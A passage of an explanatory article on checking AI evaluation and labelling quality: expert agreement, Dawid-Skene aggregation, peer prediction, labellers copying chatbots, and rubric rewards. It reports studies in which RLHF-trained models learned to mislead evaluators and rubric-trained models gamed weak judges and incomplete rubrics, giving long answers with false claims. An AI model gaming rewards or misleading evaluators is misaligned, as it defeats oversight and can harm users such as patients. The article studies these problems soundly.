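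Agreement averaged 71% between experts, and 66% between experts and an automatic grader based on GPT-5. These figures include partial agreement. Each verdict is scored 1 if the model's work is better, 0 if the human's is better and 0.5 for a tie, and agreement is one minus the difference between two scores. A tie therefore counts as half an agreement with a verdict for either side, so a grader who called every comparison a tie would score at least 50% with anyone.

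Agreement was highest for the weakest models. Patwardhan and colleagues attribute this to weak work being easier to tell apart from a professional's, but chance probably contributes too. GPT-4o won only 12.5% of its comparisons, and two graders who each preferred its work at random that often, and never declared a tie, would agree 78% of the time. The automatic grader agreed less with experts about work by OpenAI's own strongest models, which fits other evidence that models favour their own output. An average gap of five points therefore doesn't mean the automatic grader can replace an expert.

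### Is agreement between experts a ceiling?

Even if experts agree with each other only 71% of the time, a grader can do better. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) used simulations to show this in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*. Suppose every comparison has a right answer and each of two experts independently finds it 82% of the time. They are both right in about 68% of cases and both wrong in about 3%, so they agree in 71%. A perfect grader would agree with each expert 82% of the time. Under the same assumptions, a grader that agreed with experts 66% of the time would be right about 75% of the time.

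In *ClinConsensus*, a small model trained on physicians' verdicts agreed more closely with each of two groups of physicians (macro-F1 of 0.84 and 0.81) than the groups did with each other (0.77 on average). The model had probably learned what the physicians' verdicts had in common without copying individual lapses. It was tested on answers from models that were new to it, but it may have seen other answers to the same cases in training.

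A result like this doesn't show that the model is a better judge than the doctors. *What Users Cannot See* (2026), which compares model judges with the average of two experts, points out that averaging removes some of each expert's quirks. A model can therefore agree with the average more than the experts agree with each other, even if it judges no better than either.

Expert disagreement limits a grader's *measured* score. In the invented example, even a perfect grader would agree with individual experts at most 82% of the time, so a developer who saw 82% might wrongly conclude that the grader needed work. The calculation assumes that a right answer exists and that experts make mistakes independently. If they make the same mistakes, they may agree often and still be wrong often.

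### When judges make the same mistake

*The Pitfalls of Inter-Rater Reliability in Data Labeling and Machine Learning*, by the data supplier Surge AI, gives an example of a question that about 80% of people get wrong. Jack, who is married, is looking at Annie, and Annie is looking at an unmarried man. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? The answer is yes, because if Annie is married, she is looking at an unmarried man, and if she isn't, Jack is looking at her.

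If about 80% of people get a puzzle wrong, and they all give the same wrong answer, a majority vote of three random people will be wrong about 90% of the time and a vote of nine 98% of the time. In this case, adding labellers makes the recorded answer more consistent but less likely to be right. A company that pays labellers for agreeing with others would also penalise the minority who solved the puzzle.

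Shared preferences can have the same effect. The evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) tended to favour dense answers with many references, whether or not the references were credible, and the density hid factual errors. According to *Label Over Logic?* (2026), being told whether a person or an AI had written an argument influenced people's judgements of its logic more than models' judgements. The models made mistakes too, though, and remained highly confident even when assessing fallacious arguments. Developers can hide the source of an answer and compare answers of similar length, but they can only correct for biases they know about.

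Judges may also lack the time to find errors. Time also affects the quality of experts' own work. In *MedRealMM*, doctors with ample time and reference materials wrote replies that scored 60 out of 100, compared with 50 for the replies doctors had originally sent to patients.

### Did training on approval teach models to mislead?

Training could make these weaknesses worse, because a model rewarded for approval may learn to hide its errors. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has this effect on small models. In a reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In a programming task, they had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct.

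The rewards came from stand-ins for human approval. For reading, these were models trained either on general preferences between chatbot answers or on people's judgements of similar arguments. For programming, a program earned the reward if it passed the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests. The evaluators then judged answers from before and after training:

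| Task and source of reward | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers they accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 percentage points |

The models' answers barely became more accurate. In the reading task, the models learned to select or invent supporting evidence. In the programming task, they wrote less readable code that was partly wrong but passed the evaluators' own tests. The time limit affected the evaluators' judgments. Even before the models' training, evaluators chose the wrong answer of two more than 40% of the time, which is not much better than guessing.

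In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll describe serious faults they later found in the experiment's code. The code had cut the stories so short that about 87% of the training examples lacked the information needed to answer the question. The model that supplied the rewards was not given the story, so it could reward a persuasive argument but couldn't check it against the story. In the programming task, the code cut off about a third of the problems.

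Chandna and colleagues repeated the reading experiment that used general preferences, with a newer model that reasoned before answering, and gave the full story to both the model and its grader. Training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas accuracy after training in the original experiment was about 50%. The reward hacking also disappeared. When they kept the newer model but shortened the stories again, accuracy barely improved, but the reward hacking did not return. The missing text explains much of the lost accuracy, but may not fully explain the original reward hacking.

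Chandna and colleagues repeated only one of the three set-ups and did not use human evaluators. The original evaluators did accept more wrong answers, but the experiment is weak evidence that ordinary training has this effect. Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that rewarding approval can encourage a model to mislead people, and note that this has already happened in products trained on users' reactions.

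### Is disagreement noise, or are several answers right?

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats labellers' mistakes and differences in preference as separate problems. They need different remedies, but both appear in a dataset as labels that don't match.

If disagreement is noise around a right answer, the solution is to collect more judgements. In the example of experts who are each right 82% of the time, a majority vote of three would be right 92% of the time. For scores on a scale, researchers often measure reliability with the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation that reflects real differences between the answers. If one rater's reliability is r, the reliability of an average of k raters is

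kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

*Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025) reports ratings of simulated counselling sessions in Japanese, with 8 to 10 experts rating each session. On four of the five scales, a single expert's reliability was 0.20 to 0.26. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the average of 8 to 10 experts would have a reliability of about 0.67 to 0.78. The fifth scale rated how the counsellor handled a client's resistance to change. A single expert's reliability on it was 0.03, and even the average of ten experts would reach only about 0.24. The simulated clients rarely showed resistance, so the experts had little to rate.

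On this view, a developer should pay for several labels per example and train on the average or majority, perhaps giving more weight to labellers with a good record.

The other view is that more than one answer may be defensible. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, challenged the assumption that every example has one true label. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, go further and argue that developers should preserve the variety of human judgements as an end in itself (the meaning of *Selbstzweck*). They cite a study of two datasets in which labellers recorded which chatbot answers they preferred. The labellers disagreed on more than 30% of examples, and plain errors explained less than a quarter of those disagreements. People may disagree without either being wrong, for example when one wants a detailed answer and another wants a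 short one.

It can be hard to tell which view fits a given case. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot responses about mental health, with reliabilities between 0.09 and 0.30. The study attributes the disagreement to principled differences over what a good response should do, and concludes that better calibration would not resolve them. But each psychiatrist rated each response only once, so the study can't rule out that some of them would have rated the same response differently a second time. The HealthBench results suggest that experts also disagree in some cases because the question lacks necessary information. The developer should then add the missing details or reward the model for asking for them, because averaging two answers based on different assumptions may produce a label that is wrong for both.

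The choice of view changes what a reward model learns. A common formula for the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

where r_A and r_B are the scores that the reward model gives the two answers. If six of ten labellers prefer A, the best-fitting gap between the scores is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If nine prefer A, it is about 2.20. A developer who keeps only the majority verdict records both cases as a win for A, and training then pushes the scores as far apart as it can in both.

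Some methods keep more of this information. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) trains reward models on the share of votes for each answer, and has them predict the spread of opinion as well as the average. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) tries to separate errors from opinions. It discards examples with contradictory labels, as when the preferred answer is rated lower in quality than the rejected one, but keeps differences of degree, such as whether the rejected answer was "normal" or "bad".

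Recording a six-to-four split doesn't settle what the chatbot should do. If training simply maximises the average reward, the chatbot will still learn to favour A, and four people in ten will get the answer they like less. The split also doesn't show whether everyone was nearly indifferent or two groups had strong, opposite preferences. Xu and colleagues therefore want developers to publish each labeller's verdicts and to choose labellers as carefully as a survey chooses its sample. When only one decision is possible, they suggest recording the minority's reasons, as courts do when they publish dissenting opinions.

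## How is labellers' work checked when there is no answer key?

Experts can disagree for good reasons, but a labeller may also be careless, poorly trained or not doing the work at all. When a company asks people which of two replies is better, it usually has no stored answer that would help it tell reasonable disagreement from poor work. It has to include a few questions whose answers it does know, compare labellers with each other, or have someone else review the work.

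### Which mistakes each check can find

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, divide the error in a label into three parts:

error = β_j + ρ_i + σ_ijt

Here β_j comes from the item j, ρ_i from the labeller i, and σ_ijt from the occasion t. A labeller with no medical knowledge may call the claim that vitamin D deficiency raises the risk of fractures false every time, and asking a second person can expose this gap in knowledge. Someone who knows that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is may still label that claim incorrectly when tired, and asking the same person again can expose the lapse. Neither check helps with an item that misleads nearly everyone, like the puzzle about Jack and Annie.

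Buyers can catch such shared errors by mixing hidden test questions, whose answers experts have already settled, in with the ordinary ones. If there are 20 test questions and the pass mark is 16, a labeller who is right 90% of the time has a 96% chance of passing, and one who is right 70% of the time still has a 24% chance. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) cites a rule of thumb that the number of test questions should be the square root of the number of labels a person supplies, which is 20 for 400 labels. It also warns that if the pool of test questions is small, questions recur and workers start to flag them.

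A cheaper version is the attention check, such as an instruction to "select the first option". *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) points out that these are easy to recognise, so a person can pass them and still do the real task badly. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) compared attention checks with disguised test questions, using 90 labellers on Prolific, a site that recruits paid research participants. The disguised questions were better at separating accurate labellers from inaccurate ones.

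Adding test questions improves the check only slowly when labellers know that a bonus depends on the test. They can work just hard enough to pass, and a more precise test makes it easier to judge how much effort that takes. Liu and colleagues prove that under these conditions the uncertainty about who earns the bonus shrinks roughly as 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of test questions, instead of exponentially. Going from 25 questions to 100 cuts it by a factor of only about 2.4. Test questions also need answers that are known for certain, so they reveal little about how someone handles ambiguous cases.

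Blind solves, which vendors use to show that a task is possible, can also check the first person's answer. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) describes a version for language data. One worker writes a sentence that contradicts a given one, and a second worker, who doesn't know what the first was asked to write, says how the two sentences are related. If the second worker doesn't see a contradiction, the example needs review.

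When two labellers give the same answer, it is more likely to be right if there are many possible wrong answers. If two people are each right 80% of the time and make mistakes independently, a matching yes-or-no answer is right 94% of the time. If the answer is a number with ten equally likely wrong values, a matching answer is right more than 99% of the time. Comparing two solutions reveals little about the quality of open-ended work, such as slide presentations, because two good ones needn't look alike.

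Senior review can assess the work itself, but it is expensive. For *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) had at least two people independently record how research papers described their human labelling. The reviewers then discussed their differences, and a third person settled any that remained. This cost about €6,300 for 72 labelling tasks, or €88 each. To save money, reviewers often inspect only a sample, but Klie and colleagues found that these samples are often too small to support firm conclusions. Reviewers may also accept the first answer if they see it too early.

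AI agents can check every case and pass the suspicious ones to people, as in OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro. A study by Kunilovskaya and colleagues gives an idea of the saving. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the team's settled answers 79.9% of the time, while two people matched each other 79.2% of the time. The team then used it on 2,667 more labelling tasks for about €3 each. The comparison probably makes the model look better than it is, because the team had dropped 20 of the original 61 papers, including those where reviewers couldn't agree on how many tasks there were. People will also see the errors that agents don't flag only if they inspect some of the unflagged cases.

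Researchers use few of these checks consistently. Of the published, human-labelled text datasets that Klie and colleagues examined, 41% had a separate validation step, 18% reported an error rate and 9% used test questions. In the more recent audit by Kunilovskaya and colleagues, 87% of labelling tasks came with a description of the labellers' expertise, but only 34% came with published instructions and 19% with any mention of training. Some researchers may have done more than they reported. Both studies cover academic work, so commercial suppliers may do better or worse.

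### How the Dawid-Skene method works

When several people label the same item, the simplest way to combine their answers is a majority vote, which treats everyone as equally reliable. In 1979 Dawid and Skene proposed a way to estimate who is more reliable without an answer key. According to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019), they wanted to recover patients' true responses from recorded answers. *DAiSEE* (2016), a collection of video clips labelled for states such as boredom and confusion, sets out the procedure in four steps:

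1. Guess the right answer to each item, for instance by majority vote.
2. Treat those guesses as correct and calculate each labeller's error rates.
3. Work out the most likely answers again, giving more weight to labellers with fewer errors.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results settle.

The full method estimates a separate error rate for each kind of mistake, so it can allow for someone who often calls harmless comments toxic but rarely misses a toxic one. In step 3, the probability that the true answer is k is proportional to

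P(k) × P(first labeller's answer | k) × P(second labeller's answer | k) × …

where P(k) is how common answer k is overall.

Suppose the method has estimated that three labellers are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time, and that answers A and B are equally common. The two weaker labellers say A and the strong one says B. If B is right, the strong labeller is right and both others are wrong, so the probability of these answers is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If A is right, it is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. The probability that B is right is therefore 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.036) = 80%, so the majority is probably wrong. Over many items, a majority vote of these three would be right 79% of the time. The weighted answer always matches the strong labeller's, so it would be right 90% of the time.

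It may seem odd that anyone can learn these accuracies without knowing a single answer. The information comes from how often the labellers agree. If two labellers are right with probabilities a and b and make mistakes independently, then

2 × (agreement rate) − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1)

The strong labeller agrees with each weaker one 58% of the time, and the weaker ones agree with each other 52% of the time. Only two sets of accuracies produce these rates: 90%, 60% and 60%, or 10%, 40% and 40%, where all three labellers are usually wrong. The method therefore has to assume that labellers are mostly better than chance. It also needs many items, because with 100 items each agreement rate has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, more than the gap between 58% and 52%.

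### When labellers share their mistakes

The calculation relies on an assumption stated in *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) that, once the true answer is fixed, one labeller's response doesn't help predict another's. Suppose instead that the two weaker labellers copy their answers from the same source, which is right 60% of the time. They always agree, so they win every majority vote in step 1. In step 2 they therefore appear to make no mistakes, while the strong labeller appears to be wrong whenever it disagrees with them, and repeating the steps doesn't change these results.

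| | Independent mistakes | Two labellers copy one source |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker labellers agree with each other | 52% | 100% |
| Strong labeller agrees with each of them | 58% | 58% |
| Estimated accuracy of strong labeller (truly 90%) | 90% | 58% |
| Estimated accuracy of weaker labellers (truly 60%) | 60% | 100% |
| Final answers that are right | 90% | 60% |

A plain majority vote would also be right only 60% of the time in this case. But Dawid-Skene also produces a wrong estimate of which labellers are reliable, and a company that acted on it might dismiss its best labeller.

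Real dependence is rarely this complete, but among language models it is strong. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. A standard formula converts the average correlation ρ between the errors of k judges into an equivalent number of independent judges:

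k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Nine models with a correlation of 0.39 are worth about 2.2 independent judges, and adding more models with the same correlation could not raise that above about 2.6. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never be wrong when they all agreed. Dawid-Skene lowered the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 70.7% on this dataset, though it raised it slightly on another. Human labellers also share mistakes, but less than the models do, and Kohli estimated that ten human labels were worth four to six independent ones.

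Accurate models can still tend to make the same mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which were each right on 91% to 93% of a set of preference questions. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Their majority vote was still slightly more accurate than that of a larger, more varied panel that included weaker models, so the panel's variety didn't make up for its weaker members. But counting every vote separately could overstate the evidence. In up to 28% of samples, it made one system look significantly better than another, and the result disappeared when each question counted once.

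Hossain and colleagues found no single voting rule that worked best for every pattern of shared mistakes. They recommend collecting a small set of examples with trusted labels, in effect a partial answer key, to measure the shared mistakes and choose a rule.

### Paying people for informative answers

Dawid-Skene assesses labels after people have supplied them, while peer prediction tries to give people a reason to supply good ones. The buyer pays each person according to how well their answers predict other people's answers, so nobody needs to know the correct answers. According to *Buying Private Data without Verification* (2014), Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced the idea in 2005.

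Simply paying for agreement would fail, because everyone could earn the maximum by always giving the same answer. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) describes this as a long-standing weakness of peer prediction: people could often earn more by coordinating on useless answers than by telling the truth. One remedy, which *Securely Trading Unverifiable Information without Trust* (2019) uses, is to reward two people for agreeing on the same item and penalise them for agreeing across different items. Suppose half of a set of replies are good, and two honest labellers each judge 80% of them correctly:

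| What both labellers do | Agreement on the same item | Agreement across different items | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge honestly | 68% | 50% | 18 |
| Answer at random | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Always say "good" | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Copy the same language model | 100% | 50% | 50 |

The rule removes the reward for random and constant answers. But those who copy a model that labels half the replies as good earn almost three times as much as honest labellers, because the rule rewards any shared information, whether or not it took effort to produce.

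Even when no one copies, a theoretical guarantee that labellers do best by being honest doesn't make a scheme suitable for a particular job. *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction* (2021) notes that one scheme may offer a stronger guarantee than another only because it makes a stronger assumption. Any such scheme can also penalise a minority who are right. Peer prediction isn't among the quality controls that Klie and colleagues catalogued in published datasets.

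### When labellers hand the work to a language model

Workers copying their answers from an AI model is now a common risk. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 155 researchers, conducted between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had paid online workers to write free-text answers, 44 had noticed AI-written ones. This figure doesn't show what share of the answers were AI-written. It may be too high if researchers who worry about the problem were more likely to take part, or too low if some missed AI-written answers in their own data. Nine respondents admitted to using AI to fill in parts of the survey.

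The most common clues that workers had used AI were an AI-like writing style and suspiciously fast work, each mentioned by 28 of the 44. Nine had workers who said they had used AI. Almost all of the 44 had expected the problem, and 31 had taken precautions, mostly warnings and attention checks. About a third of those had disabled copying and pasting. When they suspected AI use, 25 excluded the answers, but six kept them without any special treatment.

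Suppliers also have difficulty stopping labellers from using AI. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report carried by Mint, Mercor makes its contractors install time-tracking software, partly to stop them using AI to critique AI, and its spokeswoman said that it had caught some doing so. Mercor hasn't said how many, and the software may not detect a labeller who consults a chatbot on a phone. The company also asks a small share of applicants to share their screens during interviews. Prolific lets researchers turn on a check for AI-written text.

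Checks on writing style can't help when the label is a single click. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) adapts peer prediction for this case. The buyer has a language model answer the same questions, then compares labellers only within groups of questions to which the model gave the same answer. A pair's score is how often they agree on the same question minus how often their answers match across different questions. Suppose the model called a group of comments toxic. Two labellers who copied it will say "toxic" for every comment, so both rates are 100% and they score zero. If 70% of the comments are in fact toxic and two honest labellers are each right 80% of the time, they agree on the same comment 68% of the time and across different comments 53% of the time. They score 15 percentage points because they know something about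 the comments that the model's answer doesn't reveal.

The method works only if two people's answers have more in common than two sets of answers from the cheaters' model, after accounting for the answers of the buyer's model. This held in the team's tests on toxicity and preference labels when the buyer used the same model as the cheaters. When the buyer used a different one, the cheaters' answers often still had much in common with other people's. The method also can't reliably detect someone who forms their own opinion and then combines it with the model's answer.

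To measure accuracy, Zhang and colleagues replaced some labellers in existing datasets with simulated cheaters, who either copied GPT-4 or answered carelessly. On the preference data, the method had an AUROC of 0.85, meaning a random original labeller scored higher than a random cheater 85% of the time. Ordinary peer prediction reached 0.70 and Dawid-Skene 0.68. On the toxicity data, its advantage over the next-best method was only 0.01 to 0.02. Some of the original labellers may have been cheating too, and newer models may resemble human labellers more closely than GPT-4 did.

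An AUROC of 0.85 is not high enough to justify withholding anyone's pay. Suppose ten of 100 labellers cheat and the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width. A cut-off that catches eight of the cheaters would also flag about 24 honest labellers. The score is more useful for deciding whose work to review first.

### Why copied labels look consistent

For factual questions, a model's labels may well be better than a person's. In the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, half of the researchers who answered a question about acceptable uses saw some room for AI assistance. But a preference label is supposed to record what a person prefers. If a labeller submits a model's opinion instead, the buyer pays far more than that opinion would have cost directly and doesn't know where it came from.

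Copying is hard to notice because it raises agreement between labellers, which is usually taken as a sign of quality. Suppose nine labellers each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time and make mistakes independently. Any two of them agree on 68% of questions, and the majority is right 98% of the time. If five of them start copying the same model, which is also right 80% of the time, average agreement between pairs rises to 77%, and kappa rises from 0.36 to 0.54. But the five always outvote the other four, so the majority answer is always the model's and is right only 80% of the time, even though the dataset still records nine human votes per question.

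Repeated labelling won't reveal this, and Dawid-Skene will rate the five copiers highest. Even test questions may not help if the buyer chooses them carelessly. Liu and colleagues suggest using a reward model to find questions with clear answers, but these are probably also the questions that a chatbot finds easiest. A buyer worried about copying needs questions that experts can answer with certainty and popular models get wrong. Such questions are expensive to find, and they stop working when a newer model can answer them.

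## Can written scoring criteria make open-ended work checkable?

When a reviewer gives a piece of work a single overall mark, others can't easily check the reasoning behind it. A rubric replaces that mark with many small questions, such as whether a medical answer says when to go to hospital, and a model judge can answer them for millions of attempts. Training with rubrics has improved models' work on open-ended tasks. But a judge can apply a criterion wrongly, a rubric can leave out something important, and a model can learn during training to score higher because of either fault.

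### From a list of criteria to a reward

An expert or a model writes a rubric's criteria, and those that describe a fault carry a penalty. The model judge marks each criterion 1 if it fits the answer and 0 if it doesn't, and a formula combines the marks. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, add the points for desired features that are present to the points for faults that are absent, then divide by all the points available:

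R = (Σ w·g over desired features + Σ |w|·(1 − g) over faults) / Σ |w|

Here w is a criterion's weight and g is its mark. Suppose a parent asks a chatbot about a baby's fever. The rubric gives 3 points for saying when to go to hospital, 2 for asking the baby's age and 1 for explaining how to take a temperature. It deducts 4 for recommending aspirin, which can be dangerous for children.

| Answer | Calculation | Reward |
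|---|---|---|
| Meets the first and third criteria, no aspirin | (3 + 1 + 4) / 10 | 0.8 |
| The same answer, but the judge wrongly credits the second criterion | (3 + 2 + 1 + 4) / 10 | 1.0 |
| Meets all three criteria but recommends aspirin | (3 + 2 + 1) / 10 | 0.6 |
| Empty | 4 / 10 | 0.4 |

One wrongly credited criterion makes an incomplete answer look perfect. The dangerous answer also scores higher than an empty one, because the points it earns outweigh the penalty. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) subtracts penalties and divides by the positive points alone, which would give these answers 0.67, 1, 0.33 and 0. The answers rank in the same order under both formulas, so the choice of formula matters little when training compares a model's attempts with each other.

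An error of 0.2 can have a large effect on training. If 16 attempts all deserve 0.8 and the judge wrongly gives one of them 1.0, that attempt's score is 0.19 above the group's mean. If training also divides this difference by the group's standard deviation, as DeepSeek's original method does, the result is +3.87. A single correct attempt among 16 would get the same value on a task marked simply right or wrong. The value would also be the same however few points the misjudged criterion was worth.

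Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI had language models write a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions, guided by a reference answer. An "essential" criterion was worth 1.0, an "important" one 0.7 and an "optional" one 0.3, while avoiding a "pitfall" was worth 0.9. The researchers then trained a model with 7 billion weights, using GPT-4o-mini to judge its answers. In one version, a formula added up the marks for the criteria. In another, which worked slightly better, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single score from 1 to 10. Compared with training on a 1-to-10 rating without a rubric, this second version scored, in relative terms, up to 31% higher on HealthBench and 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

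A further experiment separated the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer. The models trained on 3,500 HealthBench conversations and took a test on another 1,000:

| Source of reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Overall rating | 23.9% |
| Overall rating, judge sees a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |
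| Model-written rubric based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

Showing the judge a good reference answer, without any rubric, produced almost two thirds of the total gain. Models given that answer also wrote rubrics that worked about as well as people's, which counts against Foody's claim that experts must write them. However, someone still had to supply the reference answers. Rubrics written for each question worked better than a single list of criteria used for every question.

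GPT-4o-mini also graded the main HealthBench comparison, so a model that had learned to exploit GPT-4o-mini's mistakes would have scored well there. The gain was smaller on the multiple-choice test, which avoids this problem.

### What a weak judge teaches

Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI, several of whom also worked on the earlier study, measured how much of the reward comes from such mistakes. They trained a 7-billion-weight model in four separate runs, pairing either medical or science questions with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) marked the same answers against the same rubrics, but its marks did not affect training. On the model's answers before these runs, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while the strong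 judge agreed on 92% of both.

Every 25 training steps, the team looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the last check. It then calculated what share of them, by weight, all three panel members rejected:

| | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

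With the weak judge, the training reward kept rising after the panel's score levelled off. Larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed a similar rise in rejected criteria.

These percentages overstate how often the weak judge is wrong in general. A newly credited criterion is one on which the judge has changed its verdict, sometimes by chance, so this group contains more mistakes than a random sample would. The share of mistakes can also rise because real improvements become rarer. However, the answers also got worse on HealthBench, a separate test graded by GPT-4.1. The medical model trained with the weak judge improved from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450. The model trained with the strong judge finished at 31.6%.

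The panel can be wrong too. On about 3,200 medical criteria that experts had marked, its members and the strong training judge had macro-F1 scores of 0.80 to 0.81, compared with 0.76 for the weak judge. Some of the 15–21% that the panel rejected may therefore be the panel's own mistakes, although requiring all three members to agree reduces that risk. Each set-up also had only one training run.

The team then had GPT-5.4 describe why the training judge had been wrong in each of 53,447 cases, and another model sorted the descriptions into three kinds of error. The examples here are invented:

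| Kind of error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Full credit for part of a criterion | 36.0% | The criterion asks for three symptoms and the answer explains two |
| Treating something unstated as stated | 34.6% | The answer recommends a test without giving the required reason |
| Matching too loosely | 29.4% | The answer discusses the right drug but not the required fact about it |

The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but each kind of mistake made up nearly the same share of the total for both. A better judge therefore makes fewer mistakes of every kind but doesn't eliminate any of them. Clearer criteria might reduce the first kind, because if a criterion has only one part, a judge can't give full credit for half of it.

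### When the judge is right and the rubric is incomplete

Even a perfect judge can't penalise a fault that the rubric doesn't mention. To look for such omissions, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare answers to 500 medical questions from the untrained model and from the model trained with the strong judge. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions. Without it, the same panel preferred the *untrained* model on 78.4%. It also rated the answers from 1 to 7:

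| Quality | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

A likely explanation is how the rubrics were weighted. About 90.2% of the weight was for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a certain style, and only 8.6% was for avoiding errors or unwanted material. An expert can list the facts a good answer should contain much more easily than all the false or irrelevant things a model might add. Over training, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters and made more claims, including more false ones.

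In the comparison without a rubric, the panel had instructions to rate conciseness and to score an answer listing many items, several of them wrong, below a shorter, accurate one, so other instructions might have produced a smaller gap. The evidence linking the rubrics' emphasis to the longer answers is also only a correlation, because the team didn't train a model on more balanced rubrics to see whether the problem disappeared.

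### Does the fault lie in adding up the marks?

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found the same reversal in medicine but attributes it to adding up the marks in a weighted sum, which lets a model miss the most important point and make up the lost marks on easier ones. The study trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, and scored it on two sets of HealthBench criteria. Its score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on the detailed criteria written for each conversation, but fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on a second set, in which physicians define what a good response must get right for the user. In reply to the message "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which required that the advice to seek care not be buried in text.

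The team then grouped the same criteria by stage of care, without rewording them, and gave credit for a group only if the answer met every criterion in it. Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria and an answer misses only the one for urgent referral. Under a simple sum, the answer scores 0.9. If the referral criterion belongs to a group of five, the answer gets no credit for those five and scores 0.5.

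| Version | Physicians' criteria | Detailed criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, answers 42% shorter | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score from the judge | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |

A failure clause names a fault, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels a group's credit whatever else the answer contains.

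Summing the criteria clearly causes some of the loss, since grouping the same criteria recovered about a third of it. Shortening the answers recovered almost none. Every trained version in the table remained far below the untrained model on the physicians' criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the rest of the loss to addition across groups. But a version with all the criteria in a single group, which leaves nothing to add, scored only 36.9, which doesn't fit that explanation well. That version also gave the model less to learn from, because about two thirds of its sets of attempts received identical rewards. Omissions probably explain much of the remaining loss. Even with failure clauses, answers grew from 3,000 to 9,800 characters.

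The two explanations lead to conflicting advice. Splitting a compound criterion in two makes it easier for a judge to mark, but if the score is a weighted sum, a model can then earn points for the easy half alone.

The reversal doesn't affect every open-ended task. The equivalent score fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in creative and other writing, for reasons the study couldn't establish. Fine-tuning on good medical answers from the same collection, instead of using the rubrics as a reward, raised the score on the physicians' criteria to 66.3, so the questions and subject matter did not cause the decline.

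### Stopping early or dropping criteria at random

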